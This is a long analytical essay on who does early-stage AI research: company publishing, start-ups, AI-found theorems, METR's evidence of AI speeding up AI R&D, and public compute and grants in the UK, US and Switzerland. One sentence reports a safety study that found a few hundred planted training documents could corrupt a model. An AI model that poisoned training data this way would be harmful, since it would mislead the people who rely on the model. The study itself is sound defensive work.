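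Papers on safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of companies' papers and 12 per cent of universities'. Most of that work concerned models before release, either training them to behave as intended or testing them. The team searched titles and abstracts for keywords to find work on the risks of models in use. Such papers made up 4 per cent of the companies' total and 6 per cent of the universities'. The last column of the table shows how many university papers there were for each company paper.

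| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

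Misinformation and medicine stand out because little published research on them from these 11 institutions would remain if universities stopped working on them. Companies do relatively more research on factual and coding errors, which annoy paying customers. This fits the paper's claim that companies study the problems that affect their business, but a count of papers cannot establish why companies choose their topics.

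The counts are also crude. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients. Companies may study these risks without publishing the results, and their published output seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues work on a project that campaigns for AI companies to disclose more, which gives them an interest in finding gaps.

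Even so, the gap between 4 and 6 per cent is small, and academics mostly neglected these subjects too. One reason may be that companies keep the records of how people use their models. Even with more researchers, a university would need access to those records to study many of the risks.

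## Can companies, start-ups or AI systems do the early-stage work instead?

Companies, start-ups and AI systems all do some early-stage work already. Large companies have the people and the compute, but since 2025 they have reportedly kept more of their results private. A handful of start-ups have raised billions of dollars for ideas outside the mainstream, and most of their founders come from universities. AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics, but there is much less public evidence that they can choose a promising new direction in machine learning.

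### What companies publish

In the 2010s the large company laboratories worked much like university departments. When Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start the laboratory later called FAIR, he kept his post at New York University and continued to publish. FAIR released PyTorch, which became the standard software for training neural networks, and DeepMind published its protein-structure program AlphaFold with the code. Google published its Transformer paper in the same period. In Aghion's model, such freedom lasts only while the work is far from a product, which was no longer true of language models after ChatGPT.

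Reports since 2025 fit that prediction. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. One researcher told the newspaper it was hard to imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now. DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, some of them at FAIR, and LeCun left soon afterwards to start a company.

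In February 2026 the Financial Times described a similar shift at OpenAI, where current and former employees said managers had moved resources from experimental work to ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the company's head of research, replied that long-term research still used most of the company's compute. Both accounts could be true, since research on a better language model can be long-term without being exploratory.

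Other researchers would notice if companies stopped publishing. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, the five companies wrote 30 per cent of the generative AI papers and received 60 per cent of the citations, or about 78 per paper compared with 22 for the six universities. Google DeepMind had more citations than the top four universities combined. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote only a little over 60 papers in five years, after adjustment for shared authorship, so a few decisions at either company can remove much of what outsiders learn from it. Citations partly reflect the fame of the companies and their models, so they overstate how much other researchers learned from the papers.

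### Who benefits from a secret discovery

Anthropic thinks its unpublished findings could help its rivals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

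Releasing a product gives away part of a company's secret, because it shows that something is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar abilities, along with its weights and a paper on the method. DeepSeek had already been working on related techniques, but it also knew from o1 that the approach could work. Academics learned the method from DeepSeek, and might have had to wait much longer to learn it if DeepSeek had kept it secret too.

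A new ability shows up in a product more clearly than a cheaper way of training does. If a company discovered selective updating, the method that the doctoral student invented in earlier examples, its competitors might see only a lower price, which could also come from better chips or a smaller profit margin. They would have to rediscover the method or hire somebody who knew it. Academics would be less likely to manage either, and without the method they could not follow up the side questions that the company had no use for. An unpublished discovery therefore feeds the research pipeline of the company that made it, but reaches other pipelines late or not at all.

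### Start-ups with other ideas

Since 2024 investors have also funded several alternatives to the usual approach of training ever larger Transformers on text. Ilya Sutskever, who helped win the ImageNet contest in 2012, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. His company is the first in the table.

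| Start-up | Founder | Idea | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Safe superhuman AI, by methods it has not disclosed | $3 billion by April 2025 |
| World Labs, 2024 | Fei-Fei Li | Models of three-dimensional space | $230 million by September 2024; $1 billion in February 2026 |
| Inception, 2024 | Stefano Ermon | Text written by diffusion models | $50 million in November 2025 |
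| Ineffable Intelligence, 2025 | David Silver | Learning by trial and error, without human data | $1.1 billion in April 2026 |
| AMI Labs, 2025 | Yann LeCun | Models that predict how the world changes, in place of the next word | $1.03 billion in March 2026 |

The sums total about $6.4 billion, or about 70 per cent of the National Science Foundation's 2024 budget for all of science. The money is spread very unevenly and pays for a few large teams, whereas the foundation funds thousands of small ones.

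Sutskever was Hinton's student, and the other four founders have all held professorships. Inception shows how founders bring university research with them. In 2024 Ermon, who had worked on diffusion models for images at Stanford, adapted the method to text with two co-authors. Inception started the same year and released its first model, Mercury, in 2025. The company says that Mercury generates more than 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on one H100 chip. University researchers had taken the idea to about level 3, and the start-up continued from there. This is the conventional handover, and the start-up could not have done its part without the university's work.

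In November 2025, World Labs also released a product, Marble, which turns a picture or a description into a three-dimensional scene. Safe Superintelligence published no model and no paper in its first year and a half. It is too early to judge the two companies founded in 2025.

A venture capital fund usually has to return its investors' money after about ten years and makes most of its investments in the first few. A start-up backed in the fund's third year has about seven years to become valuable. Convolutional networks and diffusion models each took about that long to reach a product, and backpropagation took longer. A fund can therefore take a chance on an idea at level 3 but would be rash to invest in one at level 1.

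The founders themselves promise even shorter timelines. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters in 2024 that the company would spend a couple of years on research and development before going to market.

Investors can also sell early. Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had shown the public anything. Meta tried to buy it that year, and when Sutskever refused, Meta hired Gross. An early sale rewards the investors but may end the research they paid for. Start-ups also have less freedom than professors to follow a surprising result, because they have raised their money for one particular idea.

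### Problems that come ready-made

AI systems have recently produced results at the earliest stage of research. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to find values for n yes-or-no variables that meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the combinations takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, the number of steps must grow exponentially for any method, at least as fast as cⁿ for some fixed c greater than 1. The AI found an algorithm that, for any c greater than 1, takes fewer than cⁿ steps once n is large enough.

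Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), using a core algorithm that one of its internal models had found without human input. Two companies thus funded the same discovery at almost the same time, which was wasteful but also a useful check on the result.

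In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. Andreas Maier writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and that many researchers had expected it to end at 2. For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method needs about 10¹² multiplications, while n^2.25 is 10⁹. But the exponent leaves out a constant factor, which can be so large that a method is never faster at practical sizes. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, but unless somebody shows that the constant is small, the proof is a level 1 result with no application.

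OpenAI and Anthropic published these theorems, although they hold back many of their methods for training models. Publishing a theorem brings a company prestige and reveals little to its competitors. Companies will therefore probably publish their early-stage mathematics more readily than their early-stage machine learning.

Both problems also differ from much early-stage research. People had posed them long before, in 1969 for the matrix exponent and around 2000 for the hypothesis, so the AI did not have to decide what was worth asking. Everybody agreed what would count as an answer, and a program could check it.

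### Choosing what to work on

Some machine learning research has the same convenient form. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed standard on eight GPUs as fast as they can. They have cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. One early record came from Muon, a new way of adjusting the weights that Keller Jordan, an independent researcher, introduced in 2024. Less than a year later, by July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot had used a version of it to train a frontier model with a trillion parameters. Jordan had no university or company laboratory behind the contest. OpenAI hired him soon after.

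AI agents are now contenders for early-stage work as well. METR's *Notes*, a page of its shorter research updates, includes an April 2026 attempt to separate human contributions from those of agents. It is hard to conclude much from this attempt because an idea may have been in an agent's training data, the public record leaves out failures, and the model involved is far smaller than a commercial one.

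Choosing training data suits automated research too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model designs from each year from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from each of those years, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data let them reach the same scores with 12 times less compute, and better model designs with 3.7 times less. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44. Patel and Han relay the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that AI could make many such data improvements by trying alternatives and measuring the results.

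They add two cautions about their own numbers. Careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without much harm. And the main value of new model designs may have been to make large training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure.

Early results are a poor guide when a good idea performs badly for years. An AI system that chose projects by their results would have dropped neural networks once support vector machines outperformed them, as most human researchers did. A company could instruct some of its AI systems to persist with unpopular ideas, as Hinton did with neural networks, and these systems would not need salaries or permanent posts. But someone would still have to decide which poorly performing ideas should get compute.

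Companies record how well AI handles their everyday research. *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), cites OpenAI's figures for tasks that take two to four hours. OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of them on their own in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal records with forecasts derived from benchmark scores. The forecast length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. The agents are improving quickly, but a task of a few hours is a small part of a research direction, which may take years to prove worthwhile.

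METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research as a whole. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that AI doing research probably explained most of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

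The explanation is open to dispute. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) that OpenAI's progress had doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and before agents were much use. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Both companies may have sped up because they learned to apply reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a large scale, which Anthropic did about a year later. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check which kinds of research sped up. Even if METR is right, a company could double its speed by developing known ideas faster, without producing more new ones.

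AI systems that do research need compute as much as human researchers do. According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), extra AI labour roughly doubled progress at Anthropic without faster growth in compute. That rules out the strictest view, in which compute alone sets the pace, but Davidson thought a shortage of compute might still slow progress later. One reason is that some ideas bring large gains only in very large runs. In an invented example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), the mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times as large. Even a thousand AI agents testing ideas in small runs would probably overlook it.

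### Seven times faster

If new ideas were already scarce, the leading models should be improving more slowly. On one measure, OpenAI's have been improving much faster. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen, before any post-training:

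loss = −(sum of ln p over all the tokens) ÷ number of tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, and the loss is 2.30 ÷ 3, or about 0.77. A lower loss means better predictions.

GPT-3.5 had a pretraining loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fall from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.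 Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

This is the strongest evidence against a present shortage of ideas. A company that had run out of them probably could not have produced such a curve, though part of the drop could have come from more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of new ideas from that of compute. He also expected some gains to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. OpenAI's test text is code from its own codebase, so more code in training could lower the loss without any new principle.

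There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the test set is small and that scores are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. He doubted that the jump was an artefact, but could not exclude it. Other measures of ability show no matching jump. The Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. A model could predict the next token much better but benefit less from that improvement when working through a long problem.

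Models can also improve with little change in loss. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's chief science officer also emphasised when he published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while its models improved greatly. Anyone who had tracked only loss would have wrongly concluded that new ideas had run out.

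Time lags make the curve even harder to interpret. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research all at once, along with compute it had been unable to use. gw treats this as the leading explanation but does not claim to know that it is true.

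Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's researchers find improvements every year that would lower its model's loss by 0.06, but the company cannot use them for the first two years. In the third year it applies the backlog along with that year's work, and the loss falls by 0.18. In the fourth year it falls by 0.06. The curve shows a sudden burst in the third year, although the researchers worked at the same pace throughout. Even if they had stopped looking for new ideas in the second year, the loss would still have fallen sharply in the third. As in the eight-year pipeline, today's results depend on work begun earlier.

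OpenAI's next few models should help to settle this. If the burst came from a backlog, the loss will soon fall more slowly. If AI systems are supplying new ideas, it may keep falling fast, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Those advances would count as early-stage research by AI if they were new principles, not just better data or larger runs, but the loss curve alone could not show which they were. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the curve gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but neither they nor university researchers can learn from a loss figure how the company achieved it.

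## What can universities and funders do?

Funders can give academics more computing power or pay for ideas that companies ignore. Universities can try harder to keep their researchers, and academics can choose different problems. Any of these measures might produce more early-stage research, or might only help academics repeat what companies did a year or two earlier. A measure adds to early-stage research if it helps someone like the doctoral student who invented selective updating find out whether her idea works, but not if it makes it easier for her to drop the idea and train a smaller version of a commercial model. Such a model may still be useful for other reasons.

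### Public computing power

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and models from other organisations, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot began in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but NSF is now making it permanent. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners so far.

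In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre for NAIRR, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the award is $35 million over five years and that the centre will build a national portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says the money pays for operations, not research or equipment. The centre will therefore make existing machines easier to use but will not add any.

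NAIRR's usefulness for new ideas therefore depends on what its partners choose to offer. The student needs to change how a model trains, so time on a partner's chips would help her, but free use of a commercial language model would not. NAIRR also serves scientists who use AI to study other subjects, so the number of projects is a poor measure of how many involve early-stage ideas in AI itself.

Britain bought its own supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, in the £250 million first stage of its AI Research Resource (AIRR). Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, roughly 0.03 per cent of the world's stock of AI chips. If they all ran constantly, they would supply about 48 million chip-hours a year. In October 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the public research councils, replaced Dawn with a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith.

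Users get computer time but no money. The table shows three ways to apply, taken from UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a companion UKRI call for small firms, and the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026).

| Route | GPU hours for each project | Who can apply, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000, within three months | Researchers in universities, companies and other bodies, for novel AI work |
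| Rapid Access | 20,000, within three months | Small and medium-sized firms, for AI products not yet on the market |
| Open access call, closed in July 2026 | 50,000 to 1.4 million, over 6 or 12 months | Researchers and AI developers, mainly for AI in science |

The Gateway route suits the student well. Her six runs with a 3-billion-parameter model need about 6,900 GPU hours, which would occupy her own four chips for more than ten weeks. One Gateway award would cover the runs and leave about 3,000 hours for mistakes.

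A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 690,000 hours for the six runs. That is within the limits of the open access call, but it would use almost 9 per cent of its total of 8 million hours. The call also favoured subjects such as fusion, medicine and materials, and assessors looked for previous experience with GPUs. Public compute on this scale can take many unproven ideas to about level 4, but only a few much further.

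UKRI's system for allocating Gateway time may also help unusual ideas. After a light review, staff sort applications into three tiers. They serve the top tier first, with priority for newcomers, and then the middle tier, drawing lots when there is not enough time for everybody. A lottery protects an odd idea that a hurried assessor would have ranked just below a familiar one, if it reaches the top two tiers. However, one criterion requires applicants to explain how their project supports the government's industrial strategy or other priorities, which is easier for a medical project than for a theory of why networks learn.

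In November, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarised the first evaluation of AIRR, by the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities had used the machines for 414 projects. About two-fifths of all users said that access had led to innovations, products or services. The consultants judged that capacity had been sufficient so far, but saw signs of strain as a government venture fund began giving start-ups time on the machines. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* describes greater pressure, with close to 4,000 users in the first year and every call for applications oversubscribed.

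Survey respondents were judging the value of something they had received for free, so their answers are likely to be generous. The evaluation's brief, listed on BidStats as *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, covered access to compute, scientific output, skills, AI adoption and AI safety, but not whether the projects tried new ideas.

Two projects on Isambard-AI show how differently academics can use the same machine. A team led from University College London (UCL) trained a language model that handles Welsh, Cornish and other languages that developers of large commercial models have neglected. The model is useful to people who speak those languages, but the project mostly applied methods that companies had already developed. The UK AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how easily somebody could corrupt a model by planting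 documents in its training data. A few hundred documents were enough, far fewer than the researchers had expected. This is close to a level 1 observation, and making it required training models.

Supercomputers also age quickly. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking between November 2025 and November 2026. The British government plans to make AIRR 20 times larger by 2030, as part of up to £2 billion of spending on public compute, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Another consultancy, Technopolis, expects demand for AI compute to grow about thirtyfold by 2031, so the queue may still get longer. In Australia, the shortage has already pushed academics towards private facilities that may not suit their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026).

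### A model open to inspection

Switzerland used its public supercomputer, Alps, to train a language model called Apertus. Researchers at the country's two federal institutes of technology, in Lausanne and Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, using up to 4,096 GPUs. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download the weights. The team also published the training data and code, which companies that release weights usually keep private.

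In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders present Apertus as an example for other countries. They praise its modest aim of being trustworthy enough for industry and public administration, respecting data licences and covering local languages, rather than matching the leading companies.

As a model, Apertus duplicates what companies already do, but its openness makes it useful for early-stage research in a way that most company models are not. The team released checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The student could compare them to see whether most parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model stop changing late in training. She would miss any parameter that changed and then returned to its earlier value between checkpoints, but she could still learn from them whether the idea deserved an expensive test.

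A country probably needs few such models, since a second one of the same kind would show academics little that they could not see in the first. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentary committee that the government was not trying to spend huge sums on a frontier language model and preferred areas such as computer vision and drug discovery.

### Grants for what companies leave alone

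The clearest attempt to fund early-stage AI research is also British. In early 2026 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's councils, invited bids for a laboratory to work on areas that commercial laboratories were not pursuing because the research was too early or too risky. UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* let applicants choose the subject and offered one winner up to £40 million over six years and 2 million GPU hours a year, equal to about 230 chips running all the time.

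In June 2026 the government announced two winners instead of one and raised the total to £60 million. If they share it equally, each will get £30 million, a quarter less than the single laboratory would have had. Funding two smaller laboratories is probably better than funding one large one, by Arrow's argument for trying many approaches early.

UCL leads the first laboratory, SOFAIR, under David Barber. According to UKRI, it will look for new model designs, including some that run on widely available hardware. Good ideas might then avoid the long wait for suitable machines that Hooker described. Oxford leads the second laboratory, BOLD, under Jakob Foerster. BOLD will study new ways for AI systems to learn without vast central data centres. In the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, Foerster argued that Britain cannot win by outspending the largest technology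 companies. Each laboratory has £2 million for at least ten doctoral students, and the University of Oxford plans to start BOLD with 12 fellows and 18 students.

The laboratories' stated purpose is very close to early-stage research, but some of the funding conditions work against it. UKRI expects the laboratories to attract substantial matching money from industry or other partners and to work towards supporting themselves by the end of the award. A company has little reason to pay for work it has already judged too early or too risky, except perhaps to get to know the students. The directors may find it easier to raise the money if they shift the research towards what companies want.

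The timetable is also tight. Each laboratory gets about £8 million at first. UKRI planned to assess both in autumn 2026, only a few months after the announcement, before releasing the rest. Under the original call, the outcome was expected to be confirmed by early February 2027. No new idea will have been proven by then, so the assessors can judge little more than plans and recruitment. Later reviews are further apart, likely at three and five years. Six years is longer than most grants last, but far shorter than the wait for backpropagation.

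Smaller grants are even shorter. The UK government's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI): explainable AI* offers up to £10 million for speculative, high-risk research, but only for two years.

Julian Togelius and Georgios Yannakakis, who study AI and games, argue in *Choose Your Weapon* (2023) that the way funders evaluate applications rewards safe work on popular topics, where companies have the advantage. They doubt that putting words such as "disruptive" in a funding call changes much. They want universities to stop requiring grants for jobs and promotions, and to reward people who try something difficult and fail. This would cost almost nothing and would also reach academics who never apply to special programmes, though hiring committees would need some way to tell an instructive failure from an ordinary one.

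### Pay and joint posts

Schneier and Sanders advise universities to raise the pay of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers and limit salary growth for prominent professors, rather than compete for stars. They also cite studies in which people accepted about 20 per cent less pay for company research jobs that allowed publication than for similar jobs that forbade it. If companies continue to publish less, universities will become more attractive to researchers who care about publishing. But the 63 per cent pay premium that Akcigit and colleagues found for moving to industry is a stronger draw.

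Higher stipends would help students who cannot afford several years on low pay. The advice to hold down professors' salaries is more doubtful. Gofman and Jin's results suggest that students lose when professors leave, so this could damage the training that higher stipends are meant to support. Better pay would also give universities more researchers without changing what they choose to study. Students who stayed would still face referees who want results from large models.

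Universities can also keep professors by sharing them with companies. In a June 2026 speech, Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, pointed to the University of Washington, where many computer scientists hold half-time posts in companies. *The Industrialization of Academic Research* (2026), a post about the speech on the blog Computational Complexity, accepts that both sides have reasons for the arrangement but objects that "academics should not have two masters". People become academics to choose their own research and train students, and both are harder for someone who spends half the week with a company.

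Half-time joint posts with companies increase the time spent on academic work only if more than half of the people who take them would otherwise have left. If ten professors take such posts, the university keeps the equivalent of five full-time professors. If only three of the ten would otherwise have resigned, it would have kept seven without the posts. In 2021, 6.6 per cent of AI academics under 40 moved to industry, and at that rate about 29 per cent would leave within five years. A department that offered joint posts to all its young AI staff would therefore probably lose research time, but one that offered them only to people who already had a company's offer could gain.

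Time isn't the only thing that matters in a joint post. A professor inside a company can see which problems appear at large scale and may get compute for students. But joint teams tend to work on companies' topics, as Houssard found, so a joint post probably does more for early-stage research if the professor has separate projects at the university.

McNutt's speech also pointed to a simpler way to free time for research, which is to reduce regulation. She said that researchers now spend close to half their time complying with regulations, and that the number of federal requirements has risen from zero in 1990 to well over 300. If she is right, halving the time spent on compliance would free almost a quarter of researchers' time.

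### A list for depressed academics

None of these measures determines what academics should work on. Togelius and Yannakakis wrote their 2023 article for junior colleagues who had begun to despair of competing with companies, and they listed the options without ranking them. The table groups most of these options. Its last column is a judgement about early-stage research that Togelius and Yannakakis did not make.

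| Strategy | What it involves | More early-stage research? |
|---|---|---|
| Train large models anyway | Renting cloud computers for one big run | Little; it repeats company work on less money |
| Scale down | Showing on a toy problem or a small model that a method has an advantage | Yes, if the method is new |
| Reuse released models | Refining a company's model for a particular problem | Seldom |
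| Analyse released models | Working out how they function, or finding ways to break them | Sometimes, when it reveals a principle |
| Specialise | Bringing AI to games, chemistry or urban design | Seldom for AI, more often for the other field |
| Take up what few care about | Adopting a problem or method that looks unimportant | Yes |
| Try what shouldn't work | Testing ideas that theory and evidence are against | Yes |
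| Start a company, or join one | Getting data, compute and real users | Mostly later stages |

Their objection to training large models goes beyond cost. Training an AI agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft took nine days on 720 GPUs, or about 156,000 GPU hours. AIRR's larger awards would now cover that, but such a project also needs a team that works together for months or years, including engineers whose work does not count as research. Doctoral students need first-author papers, and each paper has only one first author.

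The strategies most likely to produce early-stage work also isolate researchers the most. Togelius and Yannakakis began studying software that generates video game content, such as levels and maps, when hardly anyone was interested in it. Fifteen years later, other researchers were using such software to help AI systems handle situations not covered in their training. The two professors admit that they have secure, tenured jobs. A student who chose an equally obscure subject would need to find a job long before 15 years had passed.

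They also suggest work that companies would avoid to protect their reputation. One of them helped build an autocomplete program that suggested text as if every user wrote like Chuck Tingle, an author of absurd erotic satire. It drew attention to the "neutral" English that ordinary writing tools impose, and they guess that Amazon or Google would never have approved it.

In an interview that TubeGraph summarises, Percy Liang of Stanford (not the Liang of the study of conference papers) advises academics to pick projects that either improve when companies release better models or do not depend on those models. His example is a virtual world of AI characters, which become more convincing as the underlying language models improve. This approach protects a project from becoming obsolete, but it doesn't ensure that the idea is new. Selective updating is a riskier choice by this rule, because a company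 could make it redundant by finding a better method and keeping it secret.

Liang also wants academics to rediscover and publish what companies keep to themselves, such as how to weight different kinds of training data. Although this deliberately duplicates companies' work, it may help early-stage research more than many new ideas would, because every laboratory can build on a published result.

He gives universities a third job, testing and auditing models, because they have no commercial interest in the result. Remzi Arpaci-Dusseau, dean of a new computing and AI college in Wisconsin, likewise calls universities a "counterbalance" to industry in WisBusiness' *UW AI dean says universities should be ‘counterbalance’ to industry* (2026). Most auditing examines products at level 9, so it isn't early-stage research, though it can still be valuable. Funders who want both auditing and early-stage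 research will have to fund both.

### Research that is not for industry

Liang looks for work that complements what companies do, while Raffel questions why academics should judge their work by its relation to companies. His August 2026 essay responds to discouraging remarks that students hear from people in industry, such as that academic methods don't matter at scale. He accepts much of the evidence behind these remarks, including his own work with Narang. But he argues that people who call academic research useless because companies don't use it are assuming that research is useful only if it improves a product or makes money for a company.

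Raffel does not share that goal, and has often chosen projects because they would not serve industry. His group worked on ways for scattered communities to build powerful models together without a central company. A former colleague at Google told him that this was a good subject for an academic because large companies do not work on it. More recently he has worked on the risks of AI, which he says is often directly opposed to industry's interests. He does not object to academics trying to improve frontier models, but suggests they consider whether they could do it better inside a company.

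This conflicts with the usual argument about the research pipeline, which is that universities are valuable because of what they supply to industry. If Raffel is right, a university could go 20 years without supplying anything to companies and still do its job.

The conflict is narrower than it looks, because the pipeline from discovery to use doesn't have to end at a company. A method that lets volunteers train a model together, for example, is in use once volunteers train one with it. The economic case for public funding also fits Raffel's projects better than it fits research for industry, since Nelson's test includes benefits to everybody. Companies will pay for some research that helps them, but hardly any will pay for research that exposes their products' faults.

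Even people who defend universities as a pipeline to industry have a reason not to select research for its usefulness to industry. The few academics who kept neural network research going were not serving industry, though companies later gained enormously from their work. Universities and funders that select for usefulness to industry tend to pick work close to existing products, which companies have the most reason to do themselves.

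Companies would still benefit under Raffel's principle. They could hire the graduates, who mattered more than papers in Arora's study, and a student who spends five years on volunteer-trained models learns skills that a company will pay for. Companies could also read the results, and a method for training across scattered home computers might help a company that wants to link distant data centres.

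The essay doesn't say how to choose among projects that are not for industry. Research that is useless to companies isn't necessarily useful to others. Funders who stop judging projects by companies' needs will have to ask who else might use the work, and that question is hardest to answer for early-stage research.

### Work that universities do badly

Ben Reinhardt thinks some research should leave universities altogether. He runs Speculative Technologies, a nonprofit that organises research on technology with no business case yet. In an essay reprinted by the Good Science Project, he argues that universities have gained a near-monopoly on such work and are poor at it. He is mostly referring to work in the "valley of death" between early research and commercial products.

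His main example is a programme to turn carbon dioxide and methane from the air into useful chemicals. It needed about five projects and equipment worth millions of dollars, which only university laboratories had. Each of the five professors would give it at most a fifth of their attention. Each university would want to negotiate ownership, which can take months. Students would do the laboratory work, then graduate and take their knowledge with them. So far the programme has not succeeded.

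Reinhardt complains that a student who is supposed to make an enzyme 10 per cent more efficient may notice something strange about it and spend weeks finding out why. In Aghion and his co-authors' model, that student is following the alternative strategy. The detour is a nuisance at level 5, with four other teams waiting, but at level 1 it may be how somebody finds the next principle. Reinhardt accepts that academia can be good for inquiries into nature.

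His case is therefore strongest against asking universities to do both kinds of work. EPSRC does this when it expects the Oxford and UCL laboratories to pursue new fundamentals and also to create spin-out companies. His own organisation would benefit if funders agreed with him, but Togelius and Yannakakis, who have no such stake, make the same point about large teams and first authors.

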